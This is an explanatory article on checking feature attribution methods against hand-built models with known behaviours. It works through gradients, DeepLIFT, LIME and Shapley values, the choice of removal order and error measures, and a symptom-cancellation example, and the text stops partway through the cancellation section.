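# Testing feature attribution methods on single model behaviours: interactions, cancellation and discontinuities

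## What attribution methods calculate, and why they are tested on single behaviours

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to that output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In a credit model, the features might be salary, age and debts, and the output a credit score. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is a label. Developers use these numbers to debug models and look for bias in fields including medicine, finance and law.

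Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods over the past decade, and different methods often give different scores for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its usual name and reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. 22 said they almost always apply more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had seen methods contradict each other. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another.

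The team then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite order. On images, two methods that blank out patches ranked the patches almost alike (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two that use the model's derivatives had practically no correlation pixel by pixel (0.001). When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to practitioners, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

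Researchers cannot use a trained network to check an attribution method, because its weights come from an optimisation procedure and nobody knows beforehand how much each input should contribute to a given output. They have to check the method on a model simple enough for a person to work out the contributions by hand.

### Baselines and completeness

Take a model with two inputs, y = 2a + 3b, at a = 1 and b = 2. The output is 8, and most people would credit a with 2 and b with 6. That division chooses zero as the point of comparison for each input. The reference input that stands for features being absent is called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They use a black image as the baseline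 for image models and an all-zero vector for text models. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the background frequencies of the four letters. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against.

Even for this model, a different baseline gives different scores. Against the baseline a = 1, b = 0, the input a equals its baseline value, so it scores 0, and b still scores 6. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that if the baseline is the average of the data and the inputs are independent, an input's score in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average. An applicant with an average salary therefore gets a salary score of 0, however heavily the model weighs salary. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement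 Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that in neural networks, too, a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

Many methods also aim at completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

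In the example, 2 + 6 = 8 − 0. Completeness lets people read the scores as contributions to a total, such as how much of an insurance premium comes from each fact about the customer. But it doesn't determine how to divide the total, since scores of 8 and 0 would also be complete.

### Methods that use gradients

The gradient of a model gives a slope for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes as that input moves away from its current value. For y = 2a + 3b the slopes are 2 and 3. Slopes are not contributions, since they ignore how large the inputs are, and this probably explains some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. Their six methods included the plain gradient, which disagreed strongly with the product of gradient and input. At a = 2, b = 1, the plain gradient of the linear model ranks b first (3 against 2), while the product ranks a first (4 against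 3). Both rankings are correct because the two methods measure different things.

That product is the simplest gradient-based method, input times gradient:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 6 for the linear model at a = 1, b = 2. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the baseline to zero, because $x_i$ is the input's distance from zero.

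The standard neural network unit in attribution tests is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. It forms a weighted sum z of its inputs, including a constant called the bias, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. When z is positive, the slope is 1 and the unit is on, so it passes changes in z through. When z is negative, the slope is 0 and the unit is off, so it blocks them. ReLU units can also reproduce a plain weighted sum. For example, the network ReLU(2a + 3b) − ReLU(−2a − 3b) equals 2a + 3b everywhere. At a = 1, b = 2, its left unit is on and its right unit is off.

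Input times gradient can fail where a function's slope drops to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, due entirely to x, but the slope is zero, so input times gradient returns 0. This condition, in which increasing the input further no longer changes the output, is called saturation.

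Integrated Gradients, the method that the same paper introduced, avoids the problem by taking slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope along the straight path from baseline to input, and the method multiplies it by the difference between the two. For the saturated function, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. For the linear model, the slopes never change, so the scores are again 2 and 6. In practice, a program averages the slope over about 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking completeness and using more points if the scores do not nearly add up.

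DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps to a single backward pass through the network. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each non-linear unit by a ratio of finite changes,

$$m = \frac{\text{unit's output} - \text{its output at the baseline}}{\text{unit's summed input} - \text{its summed input at the baseline}}$$

and multiplies these ratios and the weights back to the inputs, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. The score is the resulting multiplier times the input's distance from the baseline. In the saturated example the unit's summed input, 1 − x, falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2, the two minus signs cancel, and x gets 2 × 1/2 = 1. In the ReLU version of the linear model, the left unit goes from 0 to 8 on both sides and has a ratio of 1. The right unit goes from 0 to −8 in its summed input and stays at 0 in its output,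 a ratio of 0. That leaves 2 for a and 6 for b.

Since the ratios belong to single units, DeepLIFT's scores can depend on the wiring of a network as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that agree on every input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

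At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 with a zero baseline, f and g both output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider this difference between f and g a flaw in DeepLIFT. It also matters when building a test network by hand, because another design for the same behaviour could produce a different DeepLIFT result.

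### Methods that change the inputs

Perturbation-based methods change a model's inputs and observe its output, so they need no access to the inside of the model. Feature ablation, the most direct of these methods, sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged, and records the drop in the output.

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x_i')$$

In the linear model, removing a lowers the output by 2, from 8 to 6, and removing b lowers it by 6, from 8 to 2.

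LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It describes the input by a row of ones, one for each feature present, and produces many variants z′ in which some ones have become zeros. A zero might mean a deleted word or a greyed-out patch of an image. The method runs the model on the actual input z behind each variant and then fits a linear function g to the results by minimising

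$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here D is the distance between the variant and the original, so close variants count for more, and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. The coefficients of g are the scores. On the linear model with a zero baseline, the four combinations of present and absent have outputs 0, 2, 6 and 8. The function 2z′ₐ + 6z′ᵦ fits all four exactly, whatever the weights. LIME's scores match the others only under this present-or-absent encoding. Fitting a line to varied raw values of a and b instead gives the slopes, 2 and 3, as coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

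Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. For a model, one starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one after another, and credits each feature with the change that occurs when it enters. The order can matter, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With d features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values,

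$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. In the linear model, a adds 2 and b adds 6, whichever enters first.

Ten features already have 3,628,800 possible orders, so programs estimate the average. Permutation sampling, which the software tends to call Shapley value sampling, draws orders at random and averages the changes. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, gets at the same quantity by regression. It fits a linear function to on-off variants just as LIME does, but drops the penalty and gives a variant with the features S present the weight

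$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, which forces the fit through the baseline output and the actual output, making the scores complete. When all variants are used, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, but in practice the program samples only some variants. With ten features, a variant with one feature present or one missing has a weight of 0.1, and a variant with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights depend only on closeness to the original input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, reports that the choice of weights significantly affects how the fit divides non-linear effects among the features. The choice has no effect on the linear model, where KernelSHAP also returns 2 and 6.

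### Where the scores part

Every method therefore gives 2 and 6 for the weighted sum. The table compares this result with those for two functions that are not weighted sums, using a zero baseline throughout.

| Method | 2a + 3b at a = 1, b = 2 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | min(a, b) at a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 2, 6 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 6 | 1 | 1, 0 |
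| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2, 6 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Feature ablation | 2, 6 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| LIME (present or absent, no penalty) | 2, 6 | 1 | equal scores, between ½ and 1 |
| Shapley values (both estimators, all variants) | 2, 6 | 1 | ½, ½ |

A nonlinear response to a single input is enough to make input times gradient give a different result from the other methods. The other methods still agree with one another because they all explain the change in output from the baseline, and a single input receives all of that change. They can differ only if the model is non-additive, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

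The minimum of two numbers is such a case. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the input a is always the smaller, so the slope with respect to b is zero and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to a. DeepLIFT does the same on the small network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to compute a minimum. In feature ablation, removing either input reduces the output to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is twice the output. In the Shapley calculation, the whole change occurs when the second input is added, and each input is second half the time, so each scores ½. LIME also gives the inputs equal scores, but their size depends on how steeply its weights fall with distance. If the fit samples all four variants equally often, each score is ½ with equal weights and rises towards 1 as the weights of the distant variants approach zero.

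Sundararajan and colleagues, whose own method credits only a, call a preference between their result and the Shapley one "somewhat subjective". Proofs do not settle the choice either, because two theorems with different premises can both be true and support different scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a fixed definition of an absent feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores with completeness and two further properties. The 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients also made uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to those claims, but proves that Integrated Gradients is unique among a class of methods under four other sets of axioms.

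Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, and that one instead chooses a specification: a baseline, a path, and a way of making features absent. That seems right for min(a, b), but it is a poor justification for the 0 in the middle column. The output rose from 0 to 1 and only x changed, so it is hard to think of a sense of "contribution relative to zero" in which x contributed nothing. Programs can also have bugs.

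### One behaviour at a time

On a trained network, it is difficult to tell whether an attribution method is faulty or is specified to calculate something different. A common check is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, because it should fall a lot if the scores are good. But the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical check that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

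In software engineering, a unit test runs one small piece of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test fails, the engineer knows which piece to check. The equivalent test for an attribution method uses a small model with one known behaviour, an input, and an expected score for each feature. Because a person sets the model's weights, the model cannot have learned something unexpected, so a score that differs from the expected one points to a fault in the method, its code, or the expectation.

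The 2017 papers already argued this way, though informally. Besides the minimum, Shrikumar and colleagues described a network whose output saturates once its two inputs sum to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing and the gradient is zero, so ablation and input times gradient both score the two inputs 0. Their third example was a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As x passes 10, the output barely rises above zero, but input times gradient jumps from 0 to 10. They devised a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, to handle the minimum. These examples were illustrations chosen by people proposing methods, and no one ran all the methods on all the examples.

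In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) turned the practice into an open-source Python package. It pairs synthetic data with hand-built networks that each show one behaviour, and compares the scores from common methods with the expected scores. They liken these tests to unit tests, and leave it to others to find out why a method fails a particular test.

The simplest test is a weighted sum, like 2a + 3b but with ten inputs. On the hand-built networks, six methods had a mean squared error of 0.000: DeepLIFT, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling and LIME with ordinary linear regression. The only other method, LIME with lasso regression, had an error of 0.005. Lasso penalises the size of the coefficients, which pulls them towards zero and so slightly away from the true contributions.

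Passing a test on a weighted sum rules out gross errors in the code but little else, because all these methods must agree on a weighted sum. They have no common answer for a function like min(a, b), so whoever writes the test must decide which scores to expect before any method can fail it.

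## How a test decides which scores are correct

To make a test, a researcher chooses a behaviour, sets the weights of a small network to produce it, and generates inputs on which it appears. The researcher then defines the expected scores and chooses a measure of how far a method's scores are from them.

Suppose the behaviour is that two facts about a loan applicant reinforce each other. A guarantor (a = 1) adds 2 points to the credit score, a steady job (b = 1) adds 3, and having both adds another 4. A network with one ReLU unit can do this:

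$$y = 2a + 3b + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The unit turns on only when both facts hold, so the four kinds of applicant get 0, 2, 3 and 9 points. The data should contain only zeros and ones, because at a = b = 0.8 the ReLU would output 0.6, adding a partial bonus that is not part of the rule.

A program generates the data for the cancellation test in XAI-Units, a benchmark of hand-built networks by Lee and colleagues. By default, the program draws inputs from a normal distribution, uses weights between −1 and 1, and gives each feature a 50% chance of cancellation, according to the package's documentation page *datagenerator.conflicting*.

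### Why not train the network?

One could also generate applicants with the rule and train a network on them, but the network may learn a different rule. If nearly all applicants in the data have either both a guarantor and a job or neither, y = 9a predicts almost every credit score correctly. For a network that has learned this shortcut, the correct attribution scores at a = b = 1 are 9 for a and 0 for b. A method that returns these scores would fail a test whose expected scores came from the original rule.

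Very different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Lee and colleagues raise this as an objection to OpenXAI, an earlier benchmark. Researchers can derive the correct scores for the most accurate possible model of its synthetic data, but training usually produces a less accurate model. A hand-built network avoids this problem because it computes exactly the rule used to derive the scores. XAI-Units also includes trained networks for comparison, and most methods have larger errors on them.

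### Removal order

Tests most often define a feature's expected score as the model's output minus its output with that feature set to its baseline, which is the formula for feature ablation. This is enough for a weighted sum, but when two features interact, the test designer also has to decide whether the other feature is still present when the first is removed.

Take any function f(a, b) with a baseline of zero, and remove both features one after the other. If a goes first, the scores are

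$$\phi_a = f(a,b) - f(0,b), \qquad \phi_b = f(0,b) - f(0,0)$$

and if b goes first, they are

$$\phi_a = f(a,0) - f(0,0), \qquad \phi_b = f(a,b) - f(a,0)$$

Both pairs add up to f(a, b) − f(0, 0), so both are complete. The two scores for a differ by

$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(a,0) - f(0,b) + f(0,0)$$

and so do the two scores for b. Δ is zero if the features do not interact. Otherwise, the feature removed first receives the whole interaction. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each feature gets its effect on its own plus Δ/2. For the loan network at a = b = 1, Δ is 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4:

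| Definition | Score of a (guarantor) | Score of b (job) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a first, then b | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Remove b first, then a | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Remove each from the full input | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Even the ranking depends on the order, because whichever of the guarantor and the job is removed first matters more. The function gives no reason to prefer either order, but facts from outside the model sometimes do. For example, if people only act as guarantors for applicants with a steady job, it makes sense to remove the guarantor first.

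The expected score for a non-additive model is therefore partly a convention, but it isn't arbitrary. With this baseline, the guarantor gets between 2 and 6 points in every order, so no order can justify a method that returns 0 for it.

XAI-Units arranges interacting numerical and categorical features in pairs, so only the order of removal within a pair matters. Its cancellation test removes the categorical feature first and its interaction test removes the numerical one first, so the benchmark does not follow a single convention.

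Another choice is how to remove a feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways: setting the feature to a fixed value, averaging the output over its values in the whole dataset, and averaging only over values that occur together with the remaining features. The two averages are guaranteed to match only if the features are independent. Suppose half of all applicants have a guarantor, but 90% of those with a steady job do. Removing the guarantor from the applicant with 9 points then leaves 3 points with the fixed value, 6 with the average over everyone, and 8.4 with the average over people with a steady job. The guarantor's ablation score, which is the drop from 9 points, is therefore 6, 3 or 0.6. XAI-Units uses a fixed value, usually zero.

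### Measuring the error

Once the expected scores $g_i$ exist, the usual error measure is the mean squared error, averaged over the d features and then over the test inputs:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\phi_i - g_i)^2$$

If the loan test removes a first, the expected scores are 6 and 3. An exact Shapley calculation returns 4 and 5, which gives a mean squared error of 4. For any pair of features, this error is Δ²/4, where Δ is the size of the interaction, so it grows with the interaction even when the program calculates the Shapley values correctly.

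Mean squared error can be the same whether a method divides the credit differently or loses some of it. Scores of 4 and 1 also have an error of 4, although they account for only 5 of the 9 points. The average doesn't show how many features have wrong scores. If the same network had eight more features with correct scores, the error would fall from 4 to 0.8. The error also depends on units. If the credit score were ten times as large, the error would be a hundred times as large. Errors from different tests are therefore not comparable without further information.

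Sometimes a researcher knows only which features should score zero. Mask error is the mean squared score of those features. A method that returns zero for everything has a mask error of zero, as does one whose only mistake is to swap the scores of two relevant features. For images, XAI-Units instead measures the share of the absolute scores that falls on the relevant pixels. Returning all zeros no longer gives a perfect result, but giving all the credit to one relevant pixel still does.

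Other measures need no expected scores at all. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed two that XAI-Units uses where its authors could not define expected scores. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

The maximum sensitivity test assumes that similar inputs should have similar explanations. But a method that returns the same scores for every input gets the best possible result, zero, while correct scores can do worse. For y = 2a + 3b, the correct scores are 2a and 3b, so moving b by r changes its score by 3r. Yeh and colleagues call the constant explanation "vacuous" and recommend reducing sensitivity only as long as a second measure, infidelity, does not get worse. In most of their experiments, averaging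 the scores over nearby inputs improved both measures.

Infidelity measures how well the scores predict what happens to the output when the input changes. With u for a random change to the input,

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(u^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x-u))\big)^2\Big]$$

The scores here are effects per unit of input. In the loan example both inputs go from 1 to 0, so the effects per unit equal the contributions.

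The result depends on which changes the test uses. If u always removes both facts together, any two scores that add up to 9 have zero infidelity, including 4 and 5 but also 100 and −91. If u removes one fact at a time, the ablation scores 6 and 7 have zero infidelity, while the Shapley values 4 and 5 have an infidelity of 4. If all three removals are equally likely, the lowest possible infidelity is about 1.78, with scores of about 4.67 and 5.67. No pair of scores can predict all three outcomes, because the sum of two scores cannot represent an interaction between the facts. A positive infidelity therefore does not show that a method has made an error.

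Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this. When the only change is a fixed one from input to baseline, minimising infidelity amounts to satisfying completeness. With tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is optimal. Removing one feature at a time makes ablation optimal, and removing random sets of features with the KernelSHAP weights makes the Shapley value optimal. The result unifies the methods, as they say, but it also means that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

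The same problem affects measures that evaluate a selection of important features. Sufficiency is the fall in the output when a model receives only the selected features, and it should be small. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the model receives everything except those features, and it should be large. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They argue that one has to justify a measure by what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The form and purpose of the notice justify some choices but leave others open.

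### The XAI-Units experiment

Lee and colleagues used different expected scores and measures for different behaviours. These are the package's defaults:

| Behaviour or data | Expected scores | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Ablation | Mean squared error |
| One input cancels another | Ablation, cancelling input first | Mean squared error |
| One input changes another's weight | Ablation, numerical input first | Mean squared error |
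| A value of zero carries information | Ablation | Mean squared error |
| AND, OR | Change in output, shared equally among the inputs that would have to flip | Mean squared error |
| Some inputs affect all classes equally | Zero for those inputs | Mask error |
| Gradients that jump | None | Maximum sensitivity |
| Other logical formulas | None | Infidelity |
| Images of shapes on textured backgrounds | Mask around the shape | Share of scores inside the mask |
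| Text with a trigger word | Mask on the trigger word | Share of scores on the trigger word |

For the tabular tests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,000 data points per dataset: 2,600 for training, 400 for validation and 1,000 for testing the attribution methods. Each input had ten features, except in the cancellation test, where each had ten numerical features and ten more that could cancel them. They repeated everything five times with different random model initialisations and reported means and standard deviations.

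Besides the hand-built networks, the team trained a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, on the same data. It had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. All the attribution methods came from Captum, a library for PyTorch, so the results apply to Captum's versions of them. They did not run feature ablation on the tabular data, where it would have reproduced several of the expected scores by definition.

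On the weighted sum, every method did nearly as well on the trained networks as on the hand-built ones. Shapley value sampling and LIME with ordinary regression had the smallest errors on the trained networks, at 0.001, and input times gradient and LIME with lasso had the largest, at 0.006. The trained networks' predictions had a mean squared error of 0.006, so these small errors may not come from the methods.

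If the inputs have a standard normal distribution and the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a method that returned zero for every feature would have an error of about 0.33 on the weighted sum. An error of 0.006 is small by comparison.

### Expected scores from the model, the data or an intervention

XAI-Units mostly gets its expected scores by intervening on a model built to follow a known rule. Other researchers also write the model themselves, but don't use neural networks. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) generates synthetic classifiers that are transparent, so the reason for each decision is known and the expected scores come from the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) write in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that rule-based classifiers can only be used to test methods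 that work from inputs and outputs alone. This excludes methods such as DeepLIFT, which need access to the inside of a neural network.

The link between the scores and the model is easy to lose. *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, a tutorial for the Python library teex, notes that Guidotti designed his procedure to generate classifiers, while teex uses it to generate datasets with expected scores attached. Anyone who trains a new network on such a dataset faces the problem of the shortcut y = 9a again.

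A test can also avoid exact expected scores. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 22 tests from earlier papers and applied them to more than 16 explanation methods. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and an assertion about the explanation, for example that two symptoms with symmetrical roles in a diagnosis must score equally. The assertion is about the model's behaviour, although the program trains the model at the start of the test. Belaid and colleagues say that the models always learn the relevant patterns. They run each method once with its default settings, because they think most people use it that way, and give a result between 0 and 1.

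They also exclude tests for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. This avoids failing a method for its choice of convention, but it makes the tests less informative. For example, a test that requires two scores to be equal accepts ½ and ½, 1 and 1, or 0 and 0. For the loan network, asserting that the job should outrank the guarantor would be debatable, since the ranking changes with the removal order. About the only safe assertion is that both scores are positive.

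Expected scores that come from the data allow exact comparisons with methods that need a neural network, but the network might not follow the rule behind the data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) generated three classification tasks with 20 features, of which five or six mattered, and trained a network on each. In one task, the score of the first class is x₀x₁ + x₂. To get each feature's expected score, the test multiplies the slope of the true class score for that feature by the feature's value, takes the absolute value, and scales the results to add up to 1. A formula gives the expected scores for the linear task, and for the other two the program estimates the slopes by changing each input slightly. Katakam proposes input times gradient with a filter that suppresses directions in which the gradient was rarely large on the training data.

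Katakam knew about the mismatch between the rule and the network, and evaluated only inputs that the network had classified correctly, reasoning that it may have used other features when it made mistakes. But a network can also reach the right answer with the wrong features. The labels also show only which of the three class scores is highest. Adding the same function to all three would change the expected attribution scores without changing any label.

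Input times gradient would return the expected scores exactly if it were applied to the true rule. On the network trained for the linear task, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.521 with the expected ones, against 0.707 for Katakam's method, the best of the five. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the measure. Fifteen features have an expected score of exactly zero, and if a method gives them fifteen slightly different scores, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.76 even with the five relevant features in perfect order. The rest must come from differences between the network and the rule. Katakam also reports how many of the true top features each method finds and what share of the scores goes to irrelevant features. On the linear task, Katakam's method gave irrelevant features a clearly smaller share, 0.066 against 0.160 for the best competitor,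 a version of SHAP.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also train their networks, but they take the expected scores from interventions on the trained network, so the network need not have learned the intended rule. For images, they remove a part of a synthetic bird, such as a wing, and record the change in the output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those used in training.

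The comparison uses several measures. One of them, similarity, adds up the smaller of the expected and actual shares for each part and reaches 1 for a perfect match. On silhouettes of the birds, LIME had the worst similarity of six methods (0.293) but the best result (0.932) on a measure of how well scores separate relevant from irrelevant regions.

For tables, their intervention is much smaller. Each of three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's expected score is the change in the output when that feature goes down by one step. The plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 to the expected scores, while Integrated Gradients had 0.642, DeepLIFT 0.636, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

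This is close to what Yeh and colleagues' proof about tiny changes predicts. The effect of a step of 0.01 is almost exactly the slope times 0.01, so the plain gradient scores best almost by definition. The other methods, with a baseline of zero, explain the whole distance from zero. This would lower their scores even on y = 2a + 3b. At a = 0.5 and b = 1, the contributions are 1 and 3, or 25% and 75%, while the effects of one step are 0.02 and 0.03, or 40% and 60%. Integrated Gradients would return the contributions exactly but get a similarity of 0.85.

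## An input that cancels another input's effect

Chest pain suggests a heart attack, but much less so if the pain gets worse when the patient breathes or moves. The second symptom cancels the effect of the first. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, express this with a single ReLU unit:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a - b)$$

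Let a = 1 stand for chest pain, b = 1 for pain that worsens with breathing and movement, and y for the predicted risk of a heart attack. A patient with only chest pain gets a risk of 0.9. A patient with both symptoms gets 0, because the sum 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 is negative. Patients with neither symptom, or with only b, also get 0.

For the patient with both symptoms, the output is the same as at the zero baseline. A doctor would still want to know that the chest pain counted towards a heart attack and that the other symptom cancelled it. Gradient-based methods return 0 for both symptoms, which Dejl and colleagues consider misleading because it suggests that neither symptom mattered.

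### Why the gradient-based methods return zero

Input times gradient uses the slopes at the input itself. The unit's summed input is −0.1, so the unit is off and both slopes are 0. Multiplying them by a = 1 and b = 1 gives both inputs a score of 0.

Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input, which doesn't help here because the average slopes are also 0. At a fraction α of the way to the input, a and b both equal α, so the summed input is 0.9α − α = −0.1α. This is negative for every α above 0, so the unit is off along the whole path.

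Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the unit's ratio of output change to input change is 0, because its output stays at 0 while its summed input falls from 0 to −0.1. Both inputs therefore score 0.

Chest pain affects the output only when b is small enough. The straight path raises both inputs together, so b outweighs a at every point, and taking more points would not change the result.

Completeness cannot expose the problem either, since 0 + 0 = 0 − 0.

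The methods do show a partial cancellation. When b is 0.5, the unit is on, the output is 0.4, and all three methods give a a score of 0.9 and b a score of −0.5. As b rises towards 0.9, its score approaches −0.9 while the score of a stays at 0.9. Once b passes 0.9, both scores drop to 0, although the output has hardly changed.

### Are the zeros wrong?

The cancellation test in XAI-Units first removes the cancelling input, b. This raises the output from 0 to 0.9, so b scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Removing a then lowers the output from 0.9 to 0, so a scores 0.9.

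In the opposite order, removing a changes nothing because the unit is already off, and removing b afterwards changes nothing either. The expected scores would then both be 0, which is what the gradient-based methods return. The benchmark's interaction test uses this order.

In the heart-attack example, though, there is a good reason to remove b first. Removing a first would create a patient who has no chest pain but whose chest pain gets worse with breathing.

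The gradient-based methods also don't consistently follow the opposite order, in which a is removed first. At b = 0.5, that order gives 0.4 for a and 0 for b, but the methods return 0.9 and −0.5, the scores from removing b first. They match the opposite order only when the cancellation is complete, so a different convention about removal order cannot justify the zeros.

Dejl and colleagues build the order into their definition of a conflict. One feature counteracts another if removing it changes the output in one direction and then removing the other feature changes it in the opposite direction. For the heart-attack unit, the ratio of the two changes is negative:

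$$\frac{f(1,1) - f(1,0)}{f(1,0) - f(0,0)} = \frac{0 - 0.9}{0.9 - 0} = -1$$

The magnitude of the conflict is the smaller of the two absolute changes, which is 0.9 here. An attribution method hides the conflict if it gives the cancelled feature a score of 0 or if the two features' scores do not have opposite signs. It underreports the conflict if the cancelled feature's score is smaller than the magnitude. The definition and the benchmark give the same order, but the two papers share three authors, so this is not independent support for it.

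The Shapley value averages the two removal orders, which gives 0.45 for a and −0.45 for b. These scores show the conflict, but at half its size. The table gives the scores of all the standard methods and their mean squared errors against 0.9 and −0.9. Dejl and colleagues report the zero scores for the gradient-based methods. The other scores and all the errors were calculated from the methods' formulas.

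| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Feature ablation | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.405 |
| LIME (present or absent, no penalty) | 0 to 0.45 | −0.9 to −0.45 | −0.9 to 0 | 0.2025 to 0.405 |
| Shapley values (both estimators, all variants) | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 |

No method in the table has an error of zero. Even exact Shapley values have an error of 0.2025, a quarter of the gradient-based methods' error, because they give half their weight to an order that the test does not use. As with min(a, b), LIME's scores move from the Shapley values towards the ablation scores as the distant variants lose weight.

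Feature ablation doesn't use gradients, but it also gives chest pain (a) a score of 0. The unit is off when b is present, so removing a makes no difference. A method can find the effect of a only by changing a while b is absent.

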